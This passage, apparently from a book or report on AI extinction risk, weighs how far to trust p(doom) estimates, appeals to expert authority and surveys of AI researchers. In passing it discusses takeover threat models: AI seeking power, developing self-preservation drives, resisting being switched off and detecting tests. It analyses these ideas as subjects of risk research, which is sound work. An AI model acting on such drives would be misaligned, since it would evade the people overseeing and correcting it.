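So this kind of bias can be detected, and the thought experiment does not show that high estimates are impossible to check. But the bias gets much harder to detect as the floor gets lower. Finding it in a forecaster who never went below 1 in 10,000 would take about 81,000 well-chosen questions, or some 800 million mixed ones, and the whole tournament had 172. A good record on rare floods, coups and bankruptcies would show that a forecaster handles small probabilities well, but however many questions it covered, it might not carry over to extinction from AI, which resembles none of them. Anyone judging the forecaster therefore has the same problem with reference classes as the forecaster.

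Narayanan and Kapoor give another reason to think estimates run high. The logarithmic score infinitely penalises anyone who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to report a figure near the top of her range. Suppose she thinks the true chance is equally likely to be 1 per cent or one in a million. She can expect the best score by reporting the average, about 0.5 per cent, although half her confidence is in a figure thousands of times smaller. But 0.5 per cent is the probability that follows from her beliefs, so it would be an overestimate only if she had given too much weight to the 1 per cent.

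### Doing without numbers

Molly Hickman, who co-wrote the tournament paper, later replied to Narayanan and Kapoor while working for Metaculus, a website that collects and scores forecasts. She argues that everybody makes forecasts about AI, including people who refuse to give numbers. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a less clear one. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what probabilities they attached to phrases of this sort, their answers varied widely. Ezra Karger, who worked on both of the institute's projects, makes a similar point in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He says that politicians who hold hearings on the dangers of AI already assume the risk is big enough to matter, but rarely say how big.

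Hickman also values probabilities for how they change. In December 2021 Metaculus asked whether Russia would invade Ukrainian territory before 2023. The crowd's forecast was 34 per cent on 15 December, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent by 11 February, while some well-known publications were still arguing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. This is a good example of useful forecasting, but the forecasters could watch troops gather at a border, and they knew within weeks whether they had been right. People who forecast extinction from AI have no agreed sign to watch for, and if extinction happened, they would not be alive to learn that they had been right.

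Her other example is about AI. One person puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and another puts it at 10 per cent. Then an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1 per cent chance, raises their estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80 per cent chance, raises theirs only to 10.2 per cent. The size of each change depends on how likely that person had thought the attack was. But the first person's figures are inconsistent. A 1 per cent chance of the attack, multiplied by a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction after it, gives a risk of one in 100,000, which is ten times that person's original estimate. The error somewhat supports Hickman's argument, because nobody could have found it if the first person had only said "very unlikely".

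She is right that numbers expose inconsistencies, make disagreements precise and show who changes their mind, but this doesn't make the numbers accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasting extinction as an academic exercise but object to governments acting on the results. They argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that it cannot justify a burdensome restriction with a number that nobody can explain.

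They favour government policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, but oppose restrictions on AI development, which they call unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. Readers of their blog, AI Snake Oil, pointed out that if nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can be confident that restrictions would raise it. One reader used an example that he thought came from Stuart Russell. If we learned from a reliable source that aliens would reach Earth in twenty years, but knew nothing else about them, we would have no reference class or theory to estimate the risk, and would still be foolish not to prepare. Another reader replied that restricting AI could also do enormous harm, which people who appeal to uncertainty tend to leave out.

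Both readers are right, so unreliable estimates favour neither restriction nor inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor can still argue that anyone who wants to limit other people's freedom must justify it. That is a reasonable political principle, though a risk advocate can reply that AI companies also impose on others, by exposing them to risks they never agreed to.

Another comment on the blog raises a problem that better forecasting would not solve. A government choosing a policy needs to know how much it would change the risk, but a p(doom) figure is a single number that already includes a guess about what governments will do. With asteroids, scientists can calculate the danger if nobody intervenes and then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because companies already make their systems more controllable to satisfy customers, and nobody can say what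 "no safety work" would look like. The commenter's conclusion that the probabilities are entirely useless is too strong, since a forecaster can give one estimate with a particular law and another without it. Those estimates would be just as hard to justify, but the difference between them would show how much the forecaster expects the law to change the risk.

### Separating risk from ignorance

Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks much of the confusion comes from using one number for two kinds of uncertainty, randomness and ignorance. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, explains the difference with a six-sided die. You have seen three of its sides, one with a star and two blank, and you know nothing about the other three.

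Lohn uses "belief" to mean how strongly the evidence supports a star on the next roll. Only one of the die's six sides certainly has a star, so belief is 1/6. "Plausibility" is how far the evidence leaves a star possible. Two sides certainly have none, so plausibility is 4/6. If you have to give a probability, you might say 1/3, because one in three of the sides you have seen has a star. The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, is your ignorance about the three sides you haven't seen. If you looked at every side, the gap would disappear and all three numbers would be the same.

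For AI, Lohn asks an expert to divide her confidence between the evidence for catastrophe, C, the evidence against it, N, and ignorance, I, so that they add up to one. Then

belief = C, plausibility = 1 − N, probability = C/(C + N)

Very different states of knowledge can give the same probability. The table includes a pair of Lohn's examples that both come to 25 per cent, which was the concerned group's starting figure in 2023. It also includes another pair that matches the concerned group with the sceptics.

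| | C | N | I | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| 25 per cent from knowledge | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 25 per cent from ignorance | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.001 | 0.997 | 0.25 |
| A possible sceptic | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.0005 | 0.5005 | 0.001 |
| A possible concerned expert | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 0.0005 | 0.9985 | 0.25 |

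Two experts can both put the probability of catastrophe at 25 per cent for very different reasons. One may understand the situation as well as a gambler understands an ordinary die, and think that catastrophe happens one time in four. The other may have almost no evidence, with the little she has counting three to one against catastrophe. A policymaker who hears only the percentage would not know how much they disagree.

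In the last two rows of the table, the sceptic and the concerned expert find the evidence for catastrophe equally weak, though their probabilities differ by a factor of 250. They disagree over how much evidence there is that things will be fine. Lohn does not claim that the real participants thought this way, since nobody asked them. He recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that an event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

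The questions are easy to ask and worth asking, but the arithmetic for combining the answers is less dependable. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 per cent confident of catastrophe. If they are ignorant about the rest, the standard rules for combining evidence give a joint belief of 32 per cent and a plausibility of 100 per cent. If they are instead confident, to the extent of the remainder, that no catastrophe will occur, one popular rule gives 4.2 per cent for both measures, while another gives a belief of 3 per cent and a plausibility of 32 per cent. Lohn admits that such varied and sometimes paradoxical results are an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts may be no better at judging the strength of the evidence than at judging probabilities, and they have had less practice at it.

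His formula has another weakness. When ignorance is nearly total, the probability depends on the ratio of two tiny numbers. If a little more evidence for catastrophe raised the ignorant expert's C from 0.001 to 0.003, her probability would jump from 25 to 50 per cent, though she would be almost as ignorant as before. The same evidence would change the knowledgeable expert's probability much less. A government that heard 25 per cent from the knowledgeable expert would have no reason to wait before deciding what to do. If it heard that figure from the ignorant expert, it would have good reason to pay for more evidence, though not necessarily to put off every precaution until the evidence arrived.

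## When an expert's word is evidence

Most people who hear a probability of extinction cannot check the reasoning behind it, so they have to decide how far to trust whoever gave it. They constantly do the same with other subjects, as when patients accept a doctor's diagnosis or shareholders accept an auditor's report, usually without following the details. Patients who rejected every diagnosis they could not verify would mostly harm their own health, so relying on authority can be reasonable, even though logic textbooks used to list the appeal to authority among the fallacies.

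Philosophers disagree about how far this deference should go. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange 2025) discusses the two main views while asking when people should trust the answers of AI systems. On one view, an expert's judgement should replace your own reasons, because if she is reliably better than you, mixing in your own opinion only makes you less accurate. Lange prefers the other, on which her judgement is a weighty reason among others. He would hold back from deferring if the question lay outside the authority's tested field, if the authority had a record of bias or repeated errors, if a comparably reliable authority disagreed, or if he had evidence the authority had probably not considered. These conditions apply equally well to human experts. Extinction from AI lies at least partly outside any expert's tested field, and eminent people disagree about it, so even someone who normally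 defers has reason not to adopt Hinton's figure as it stands.

### Walton's six questions

The philosopher Douglas Walton spent much of his career on how to tell a sound appeal to expertise from a fallacious one. Walton (2014), in *On a Razor's Edge*, gives the argument a simple form: E is an expert in a subject that includes claim A, E asserts A, and so A is true. He calls the argument defeasible, meaning that it is reasonable to accept for now but can fail when new information arrives. Anyone who hears it should ask:

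1. How credible is E as an expert?
2. Is E an expert in the field that A belongs to?
3. What did E say that implies A?
4. Is E personally reliable?
5. Is A consistent with what other experts say?
6. Does E have evidence for A?

Questioning an expert's word is not always enough to defeat an argument that relies on it. Someone who cites an expert ought to know the expert's evidence, but a critic who hints that the expert is dishonest needs some grounds for doing so.

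The warnings of September 2026 do badly on several of these questions. Newspapers that joined Hubinger's probability to Coxon's date failed the third, because neither man had said what they reported. Anyone who cites Hinton for a 10 per cent risk also fails it if they omit his remark, in the same answer, that nobody knows how to make such an estimate. Walton thinks one of the most common faults is citing "experts" without naming them, as Coxon did with "the people building AI". Hubinger partly repaired this by putting his own name and number to the claim, but he did not give the evidence that the sixth question requires. Stephen Hawking was a great physicist with no particular knowledge of AI, yet Ball complains that people treated his prophecies with "guru-like gravitas".

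Walton argues that an appeal to expert opinion becomes a fallacy when someone treats the expert as beyond question. Psychologists describe a halo effect that makes people give authorities' statements too much credit. A clever speaker can exploit this effect by making anyone who asks a question look presumptuous, as Senator Sanders did when he said that only a "moron" would not listen.

An unsound appeal to authority can still have a true conclusion. Walton borrows an example from the philosopher John Pollock, in which an object looks red and you then learn that a red light is shining on it. You lose your reason for thinking the object is red, but it may still be red. Similarly, if Hinton turns out to know little about epidemics, his word is weaker evidence on whether one could kill everybody, but that doesn't show he is wrong.

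The philosopher Moti Mizrahi thinks that even careful appeals to experts are weak. In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, he cites evidence that experts judging under uncertainty do little better than novices or chance, and that they share most of the novices' biases. Walton replies that this is a reason to question experts closely, not to dismiss them. Both positions make sense if expertise helps more with some questions than others. An AI researcher's account of how a model behaved in testing is ordinary professional knowledge, but her forecast of human extinction is a judgement under great uncertainty, the kind that Mizrahi's evidence most undermines.

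### Choosing between Hinton, Bengio and LeCun

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn of extinction. LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, told the *Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that the idea of AI as a threat to humanity was "complete B.S."

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) lists five kinds of evidence that a novice in this position can use: the arguments the experts give, agreement from other experts, credentials and other appraisals by people qualified to judge, signs of interest or bias, and track records. Credentials do not help here. Hinton's Nobel prize sets him a little apart, but it rewarded the same line of work, and no prize committee has assessed any of the three on the question of human survival. All three also have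 a company, a cause or a reputation at stake.

Experts' arguments are more useful, though a novice can judge them only indirectly. LeCun holds that language models don't understand the physical world and cannot plan well, so human-level AI will need a different design, and engineers can build objectives and guardrails into it. He adds that the wish to dominate comes from evolution, not intelligence. A novice cannot tell whether such guardrails would work, but Goldman points out that she can see whether each side answers the other. If one expert keeps producing rebuttals and the other never does, the first probably knows more, even if the novice cannot assess the rebuttals themselves. Quick, smooth answers are weaker evidence of expertise, because coaching produces them too.

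Bengio does somewhat better on this test. His 2024 essay addressed the sceptics' objections one at a time, whereas LeCun's point about evolution does not answer the argument that an AI could seek power merely because power helps with almost any goal. But LeCun's prediction of a different design is a real reply to anyone who reasons from the misbehaviour of current models, and someone may write longer rebuttals because they care more about the subject.

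Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given date in 2130, but anyone there that day can check. An expert who is repeatedly right about such things must know something that others don't.

Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were all right about neural networks when most of their field had given up on them. That is a remarkable success, but because they share it, it gives no reason to trust one over another. Their later forecasts are less impressive. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and he later said he had spoken too broadly. In January 2022 LeCun said on Lex Fridman's podcast that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves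 when someone pushes the table. Within about a year, models were answering such questions correctly. In 2023 Hinton and Bengio both said they now expected human-level AI much sooner than they had before. Hinton has therefore both overestimated and underestimated the speed of AI progress, and LeCun has been too sceptical at least once. None of these forecasts concerned whether people would keep control of AI.

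The three also share much of their training. LeCun was a postdoctoral researcher in Hinton's laboratory, and Bengio later worked with LeCun at Bell Labs. Differences in training therefore cannot explain much of their disagreement. More likely, the evidence is thin enough that people who know it equally well can reach opposite conclusions.

### Whose field is human extinction?

Walton's second question causes the most trouble. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, defends Coxon against people who called him an entry-level employee, since he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. But Marcus sees little reason to think people at the AI companies understand the world outside their specialism. In particular, they seem to him to know nothing about war, although they are in effect predicting one between humans and machines. He has never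 seen any of them give a sophisticated explanation of how a hostile superintelligence would kill every human being.

Marcus is describing what the philosopher Nathan Ballantyne calls trespassing. In *Epistemic Trespassing* (2019), he defines an expert as someone with enough of a field's evidence to answer its questions and enough skill to interpret that evidence. A trespasser is an expert in one field who passes judgement in another. Ballantyne's leading example is the chemist Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel prizes and then insisted that huge doses of vitamin C could treat cancer. When medical researchers tested the treatment and found that it did not work as he claimed, Pauling accused them of fraud.

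Some questions span several fields. Ballantyne calls these hybridized questions, and one of his examples is what killed the dinosaurs. Answering it requires palaeontology, geology, climatology and oceanography, and nobody is expert in all of them. Human extinction from AI is at least as mixed a question, because it involves machine learning, epidemiology, military strategy and the study of how governments behave in a crisis.

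Ballantyne considers three defences a trespasser might offer and thinks they seldom succeed. One is that the other field contains nothing relevant. Risk advocates use a version of this when they compare a superintelligence to a chess program that will win by moves nobody can foresee, since the details of epidemiology would then hardly matter. That might hold for an AI with practically unlimited abilities, but it is a poor defence of a forecast for the next few years, because isolated communities and the limited number of warheads would be serious obstacles to an AI only somewhat better than people. Another defence is that the trespasser's own evidence is conclusive, which nobody can plausibly claim about extinction.

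Trespassers can also claim that their skills carry over. Ballantyne describes an experiment from 1908, repeated in 1941, in which boys shot at a target under water. Those who had first learned how water bends light adjusted faster when the experimenters changed the target's depth. The principle helped because it applied to both the old task and the new one. An AI researcher who knows how trained systems exploit badly specified goals can reasonably apply that knowledge to future AI systems, but it doesn't help her answer questions about quarantine.

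He recommends that trespassers either acquire the missing expertise or give up their confident answers. They can also speak conditionally. A machine-learning researcher could say that if some pathogen can reach every settlement, then a model of a certain ability could help to design it, and leave biologists to judge whether such a pathogen is possible. Levy and Varley are more lenient. In *Mind the guardrails*, they argue that people with relevant skills and evidence can justify trespassing more often than most philosophers have recognised, provided they also have a good sense of how and to whom to defer. A layperson can therefore listen for whether the speaker says which parts of the warning come from other fields, and whose work in those fields the speaker is relying on.

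Critics have to meet the same standard. Marcus is a cognitive scientist, not a military historian. LeCun is confident that defences will keep pace with attacks, but that is partly a claim about institutions, which he has studied no more than Hinton has. Vermeer's team at RAND came closest to working across the fields, but they left out whether an AI would want to kill anyone. If only an expert on the whole question could speak, neither the people warning of extinction nor their critics could. The objection is more useful as a reason to give each speaker's word more weight on the steps he knows. Hinton and Bengio's word counts most on what AI systems may become able to do and how training can go wrong, and much less on whether eight billion people would die as a result.

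### What experts have got wrong about AI

AI researchers have a long record of predictions in their own field, and much of it is poor. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts contradicted one another widely, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from earlier predictions that had already failed. Both groups most often put the date 15 to 25 years ahead. Armstrong and Sotala had expected poor results because people learn to judge well when they find out quickly whether they were right, which these forecasters could not do.

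Later work suggests that the errors have changed direction. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts underestimated how likely that decade's progress was, though they did better than the superforecasters. In Katja Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, thirteen years earlier than in a similar survey the year before. A layperson therefore cannot correct experts' dates by always adding or always subtracting a few years.

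Critics sometimes describe risk advocates' record as much worse than this. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus approvingly quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that almost all their predictions have been wrong. Mock gives no tally in the passage, and his claim is hard to reconcile with recent forecasts of AI capabilities, which have more often been too low. He has a better case on politics, where he accuses risk advocates of expecting officials to respond sensibly to careful arguments, and of failing to foresee how an American government would try to seize control of AI once told it was decisive. People working outside their field can be expected to make this kind of mistake.

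*Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, by the research group AI Impacts, includes an argument from expert opinion. The argument is that the people best placed to judge the risk are AI researchers, forecasters, specialists in AI risk, relevant social scientists and some others, and that the median members of these groups often give a substantial probability, for example between 0.4 and 5 per cent, to extinction or a similar loss of human power. AI Impacts also gives the counterargument that most of these groups have not demonstrated skill at forecasting, and that none, as far as AI Impacts knows, has done so for speculative events more than five years ahead. The forum post *Red teaming existential risk from AI* raises the same doubt, citing Tetlock's research against forecasts that look more than ten years ahead.

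The counterargument is sound, but the experts can be "best placed" without being well placed. Their lack of a long-range forecasting record also weakens low estimates as much as high ones, so it gives a reader no reason to replace 5 per cent with 0.4 per cent.

### The arithmetic of testimony

How much should a warning change someone's mind? Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives an answer once she has settled two things. One is her prior, the probability she gave before hearing the warning. The other is the likelihood ratio, how many times likelier the expert would be to give the warning if the danger were real than if it were not. Then

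odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

If her prior is 1 per cent (odds of 1 to 99) and the ratio is 3, one warning raises the odds to 3 to 99, or about 3 per cent. Each additional expert who independently gives the same warning multiplies the odds by 3 again.

| Independent warnings | Probability that the danger is real |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 2.9% |
| 2 | 8.3% |
| 5 | 71% |
| 10 | 99.8% |

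The result for ten looks like a triumph for the appeal to authority, but it depends on the word "independently". Goldman shows why. Let H be the claim that the danger is real, and X and Y the events that two experts believe it. The likelihood ratio for both together is

[p(X given H) / p(X given not-H)] × [p(Y given X and H) / p(Y given X and not-H)]

If Y believes whatever X believes, both probabilities in the second bracket are 1, so the bracket equals 1 and Y's agreement adds no evidence. The same holds if Y agrees with X 80 per cent of the time whether or not H is true, because the bracket is then 0.8/0.8. If nine of ten experts merely echo the tenth, the probability therefore stays at 2.9 per cent. If each of the nine does a little checking, enough for a ratio of 1.1, the total ratio is 3 × 1.1⁹, or about 7, and the probability rises only to 6.7 per cent.

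In *When experts disagree*, David Coady disputes the general principle, arguing that Goldman's proof relies on an illegitimate assumption and that Goldman's examples are unpersuasive. The principle can have exceptions. If ten good engineers all trust the same colleague, their trust is some evidence that she is reliable. But a layperson who already knows she is reliable learns little more from their trust in her.

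The people who warn about AI are only partly independent of one another. Talking Points Memo calls the insiders who compare their probabilities of extinction a "very strange niche community", and many of them have read the same few books and essays. Goldman allows that an expert who hears a colleague's reasons, looks for flaws and then agrees adds evidence. A shared argument that many able people have tested is less likely to contain a silly mistake, but if they all miss a deeper flaw, they will all be wrong.

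It is easy to double-count experts' views. Hinton, for example, had already lowered his public estimate to allow for other people's views, so anyone who averages it with his colleagues' estimates counts the colleagues twice.

The same calculation can include dissent. Suppose LeCun is three times as likely to offer reassurance if the danger is not real as if it is, so that his reassurance multiplies the odds by 1/3. If Hinton's and Bengio's warnings are independent, the three statements together multiply the odds by 3 × 3 × 1/3 = 3, and the probability is 2.9 per cent. If Bengio's warning adds no evidence to Hinton's, LeCun's reassurance offsets both warnings and the probability returns to 1 per cent.

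An expert's decision not to warn is also evidence. If 60 per cent of experts would warn when the danger is real and 20 per cent when it is not, a warning has a ratio of 3, and silence from an expert who is free to warn has a ratio of 40/80, or 1/2. If four out of ten independent experts warn, the combined ratio is 3⁴ × (1/2)⁶, or about 1.3, which raises the probability from 1 to only 1.3 per cent. Someone who heard only from the four would reach 45 per cent. A list of famous signatories misleads readers in the same way unless they also know how many comparable people declined to sign.

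Nobody has measured this ratio, and the doubts about long-range forecasting suggest it is lower than 3. If it were 1.2, even ten fully independent warnings would raise the probability to only about 6 per cent.

### Setting the names aside

Risk advocates can accept most of this. They may say that an eminent person's endorsement shows only that a claim deserves a hearing, and the arithmetic supports that. Extinction would be so bad that a rise from 1 to 3 per cent is a good reason to examine the argument, though not to believe that AI will kill everyone. Speakers rely too heavily on eminent names only when they use them to end the discussion.

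They can also point out that critics rely on authorities too. Ball relies on Bender and Mitchell. The Los Angeles Times' *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026) relies on Vermeer, who says that extinction forecasts pass for expert predictions but are "better understood as prophecies", because each depends on untestable assumptions. This article also has trouble with Walton's third question, because it states flatly that AI is not poised to extinguish humankind, while Vermeer's team had written that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out".

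The best reply is that anyone can examine the arguments without relying on who endorses them. Nine of the ten arguments on AI Impacts' list do not need an expert's endorsement. One is a general form of the chimpanzee analogy, and a reader without a degree can consider the objection listed with it, that elephants are much cleverer than beetles but have not obviously dominated them. AI Impacts still attaches names to most of the arguments, listing prominent people who have discussed eight of the ten favourably. It also warns that the ten often describe the same scenarios and use the same evidence, so simply counting them repeats the mistake of counting experts who echo one another.

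A layperson who works through the arguments will still have to take some facts on trust, such as how often models detect that they are being tested. An AI researcher is a much better source on these facts than on whether AI will cause human extinction, because the facts lie within her field and researchers at another laboratory can check what she says.

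## What surveys and signed statements show about expert opinion

The insiders whose estimates of extinction risk made news in 2026 gave high figures. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several. The highest, above Irving's, is from Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly put the risk at 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. But people who volunteer estimates in public are not a representative sample of their profession, so finding out what the field believes requires asking researchers who haven't done so.

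### The survey of 2,778 researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has run the best-known survey of this kind since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the October 2023 round, though it was not published in a journal until October 2025. The researchers found working email addresses for 18,459 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered each person $50 for about 15 minutes' work, and 2,778 (15 per cent) replied.

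Each respondent got one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random. Everyone also got a more general question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table combines the paper's figures with those in AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

| Outcome in the question | Answers | Median | Mean | Gave 10% or more |
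|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| Future AI advances cause the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

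The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers.

The median in the second row should not be higher than the median in the first. Loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so it cannot be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the respondents who read about loss of control gave a median twice as high. This looks like the mistake Tversky and Kahneman's forecasters made about Poland, when naming a cause made the outcome seem more likely.

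Wording affected estimates of dates much more than answers about extinction. Respondents gave a 50 per cent chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but those asked about every occupation gave the same chance by 2116, although an occupation is little more than a bundle of tasks. Respondents who had to name a year for a 50 per cent chance of high-level machine intelligence put it 17 years away, while those who had to name a probability for given years put it 34 years away. The answers about extinction may have been steadier partly because people who are unsure tend to pick the same round numbers.

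In the 2022 tournament's follow-up, laypeople's estimates fell sharply when they saw examples of rare events, such as lightning strikes, which suggests that 5 per cent may just be a way of saying "very unlikely". Grace answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that somebody who meant one in a million would probably have entered 0 or 1, and that many respondents gave figures well above 5. That is a good reply to the idea that the whole distribution is a misunderstanding, but it doesn't show how those respondents would have answered after seeing the same examples.

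Grace is more open about the survey's failure to separate extinction from other outcomes. Newspapers reported a 5 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity, but all three extinction questions include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the general question mentions extinction only as an example. Grace says it is unclear how much of the probability belongs to literal extinction. She sees some evidence that the share is low, since some respondents wrote in other disasters. The survey therefore measures existential risk, not extinction alone. Among the large exercises, the 2022 tournament came closer to measuring the risk of extinction itself.

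The answers are also three years old. Grace ran the survey again in 2024 but had not published the results by October 2025, so it is unclear whether researchers would still answer 5 per cent after the last three years. The median for extremely bad outcomes stayed at 5 per cent in the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, while the mean fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023. A different team's 2019 survey of researchers, which Grace and colleagues cite, found a median of 2 per cent.

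### The 85 per cent who did not reply

Non-response bias arises when the people who answer a survey hold different opinions from those who don't. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read this survey's questions and declined to take part, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. He thought many of them took the perspective of "AI-doomers", and he objected to having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the questions named no mechanism for extinction. Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored the invitation because she generally doesn't answer strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that replies came mostly from junior people and those keen to be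 heard.

The data partly support her. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had replied and 589 who had not. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 per cent as likely to reply as the average, and the share of people working in industry was 61 per cent as large among those who replied as among those who didn't. Neither difference seems to have affected the results much. Academics and industry researchers had the same median answer, and 59 per cent of highly cited researchers gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 per cent chance, compared with 58 per cent of all respondents. The share was lower, at 48 per cent, among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field.

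How much bias would it take to overturn the result? Call researchers "worried" if they give at least 5 per cent to an extremely bad outcome. Let s be their true share of the field, and suppose they are k times as likely to reply as everyone else. Their share of the replies is then

ks / (ks + 1 − s)

The survey found 58 per cent. The table shows which reply rates would produce that result, given an overall rate of 15 per cent.

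| True share of worried researchers | k | Reply rate among the worried | Reply rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 1 | 15% | 15% |
| 50% | 1.4 | 17% | 13% |
| 25% | 4.1 | 35% | 8% |
| 10% | 12 | 87% | 7% |

The claim that most AI researchers put the risk at 5 per cent or more is fragile. It could be false if 17 per cent of worried researchers answered the survey and only 13 per cent of the others did, which is plausible. The claim that a large minority put the risk that high is much safer. If only a tenth of the field were worried, nearly nine in ten of those researchers would have had to answer an unsolicited survey email.

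AI Impacts tried to limit the difference between people who responded and people who didn't. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk, and 95 per cent of those who answered anything reached the end. Grace's best argument in the *FAQ* is that respondents who had at most chatted about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent. People who have hardly thought about a subject are unlikely to have joined a survey to promote their views on it, so enthusiasts did not produce the median. However, the argument doesn't account for sceptics who looked at the questions and left, and 492 of the 3,270 people who opened the survey answered nothing.

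### Asking about worries

In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London say they think it is a mistake to ask researchers for probabilities. They object that Grace's questions treat respondents as if they had privileged access to the future, and hide how uncertain and varied their opinions are. Their own survey, from the summer of 2024, asked an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?"

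Only 3.4 per cent of researchers gave an answer that the team classed as existential risk. More named malicious use (10.6 per cent), misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) or jobs (7.1). The team counted "alignment and control", "advanced AI", "safety" and "disempowerment" separately. Adding all of these gives at most 12 per cent, since one answer could fall under several headings. Of the researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, 5 per cent worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 per cent of those who did not.

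This appears to contradict Grace, but a researcher can consistently give both answers. Someone who thinks extinction has a 5 per cent chance and misinformation is already everywhere may well name misinformation rather than extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues have good evidence that extinction is not what preoccupies most of the field, although the open letters alone might suggest that it is. Their question cannot show that the other 96.6 per cent consider the risk small. The survey better supports their conclusion that researchers see AI as a "normal technology", since 87 per cent of respondents thought the benefits at least balanced the risks.

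Non-response is a bigger problem here than in Grace's survey. The team emailed 99,516 authors of papers on arXiv, the online archive where AI researchers post their work, and offered no payment. It reports a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people in the analysis are about 4 per cent of those invited. The team expects some self-selection, and 77 per cent of the sample were at universities or research organisations.

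### Do the unworried know the arguments?

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) examines why researchers disagree, which medians do not show. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had written machine-learning papers, and got 111 responses. He asked how much they agreed with nine statements from earlier interviews with researchers, and how well they knew certain technical ideas.

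The answers tended to fall into two groups. Respondents in the first group saw AI as a controllable tool and tended to think that future systems will have no goals of their own, that people can always switch off an AI that behaves badly, and that others overstate the catastrophic risks. Those in the second group saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. The groups are loose, because Field linked two beliefs wherever their correlation reached 0.25, a level at which one belief accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the other.

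The tool camp knew less about AI safety. Across the whole sample, 63 per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea behind Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking, or had only heard the name. A third were as unfamiliar with the alignment problem. Since the least concerned were also the least familiar with such concepts, Field suggests that communication about safety should start by teaching these concepts.

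On that reading, some researchers are complacent because they don't know the arguments. A researcher who has never encountered the argument for instrumental goals may think an off switch is enough, because she doesn't know why a system might try to stop her from using it. But concern could equally lead to familiarity with the arguments. People who already fear advanced AI have a reason to read about it and to take jobs in safety, while those who find the idea silly do not. Some of the vocabulary is also used mainly by a small community. People mostly encounter "coherent extrapolated volition", another of Field's test terms, in that community's work, and a researcher can understand the problem of specifying human values without having come across the phrase.

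Grace and colleagues found the same pattern and left both explanations open. Respondents who had thought a lot about the question gave a median estimate of 9 per cent, against 5 per cent for those who had thought little about it. The 2023 study of sceptics and concerned experts provides some evidence for choosing between the explanations. Its sceptics studied the arguments at length and hardly changed their estimate, so ignorance of the arguments cannot explain their lack of concern. But most of them were forecasters, so machine-learning researchers who haven't encountered the arguments might react differently.

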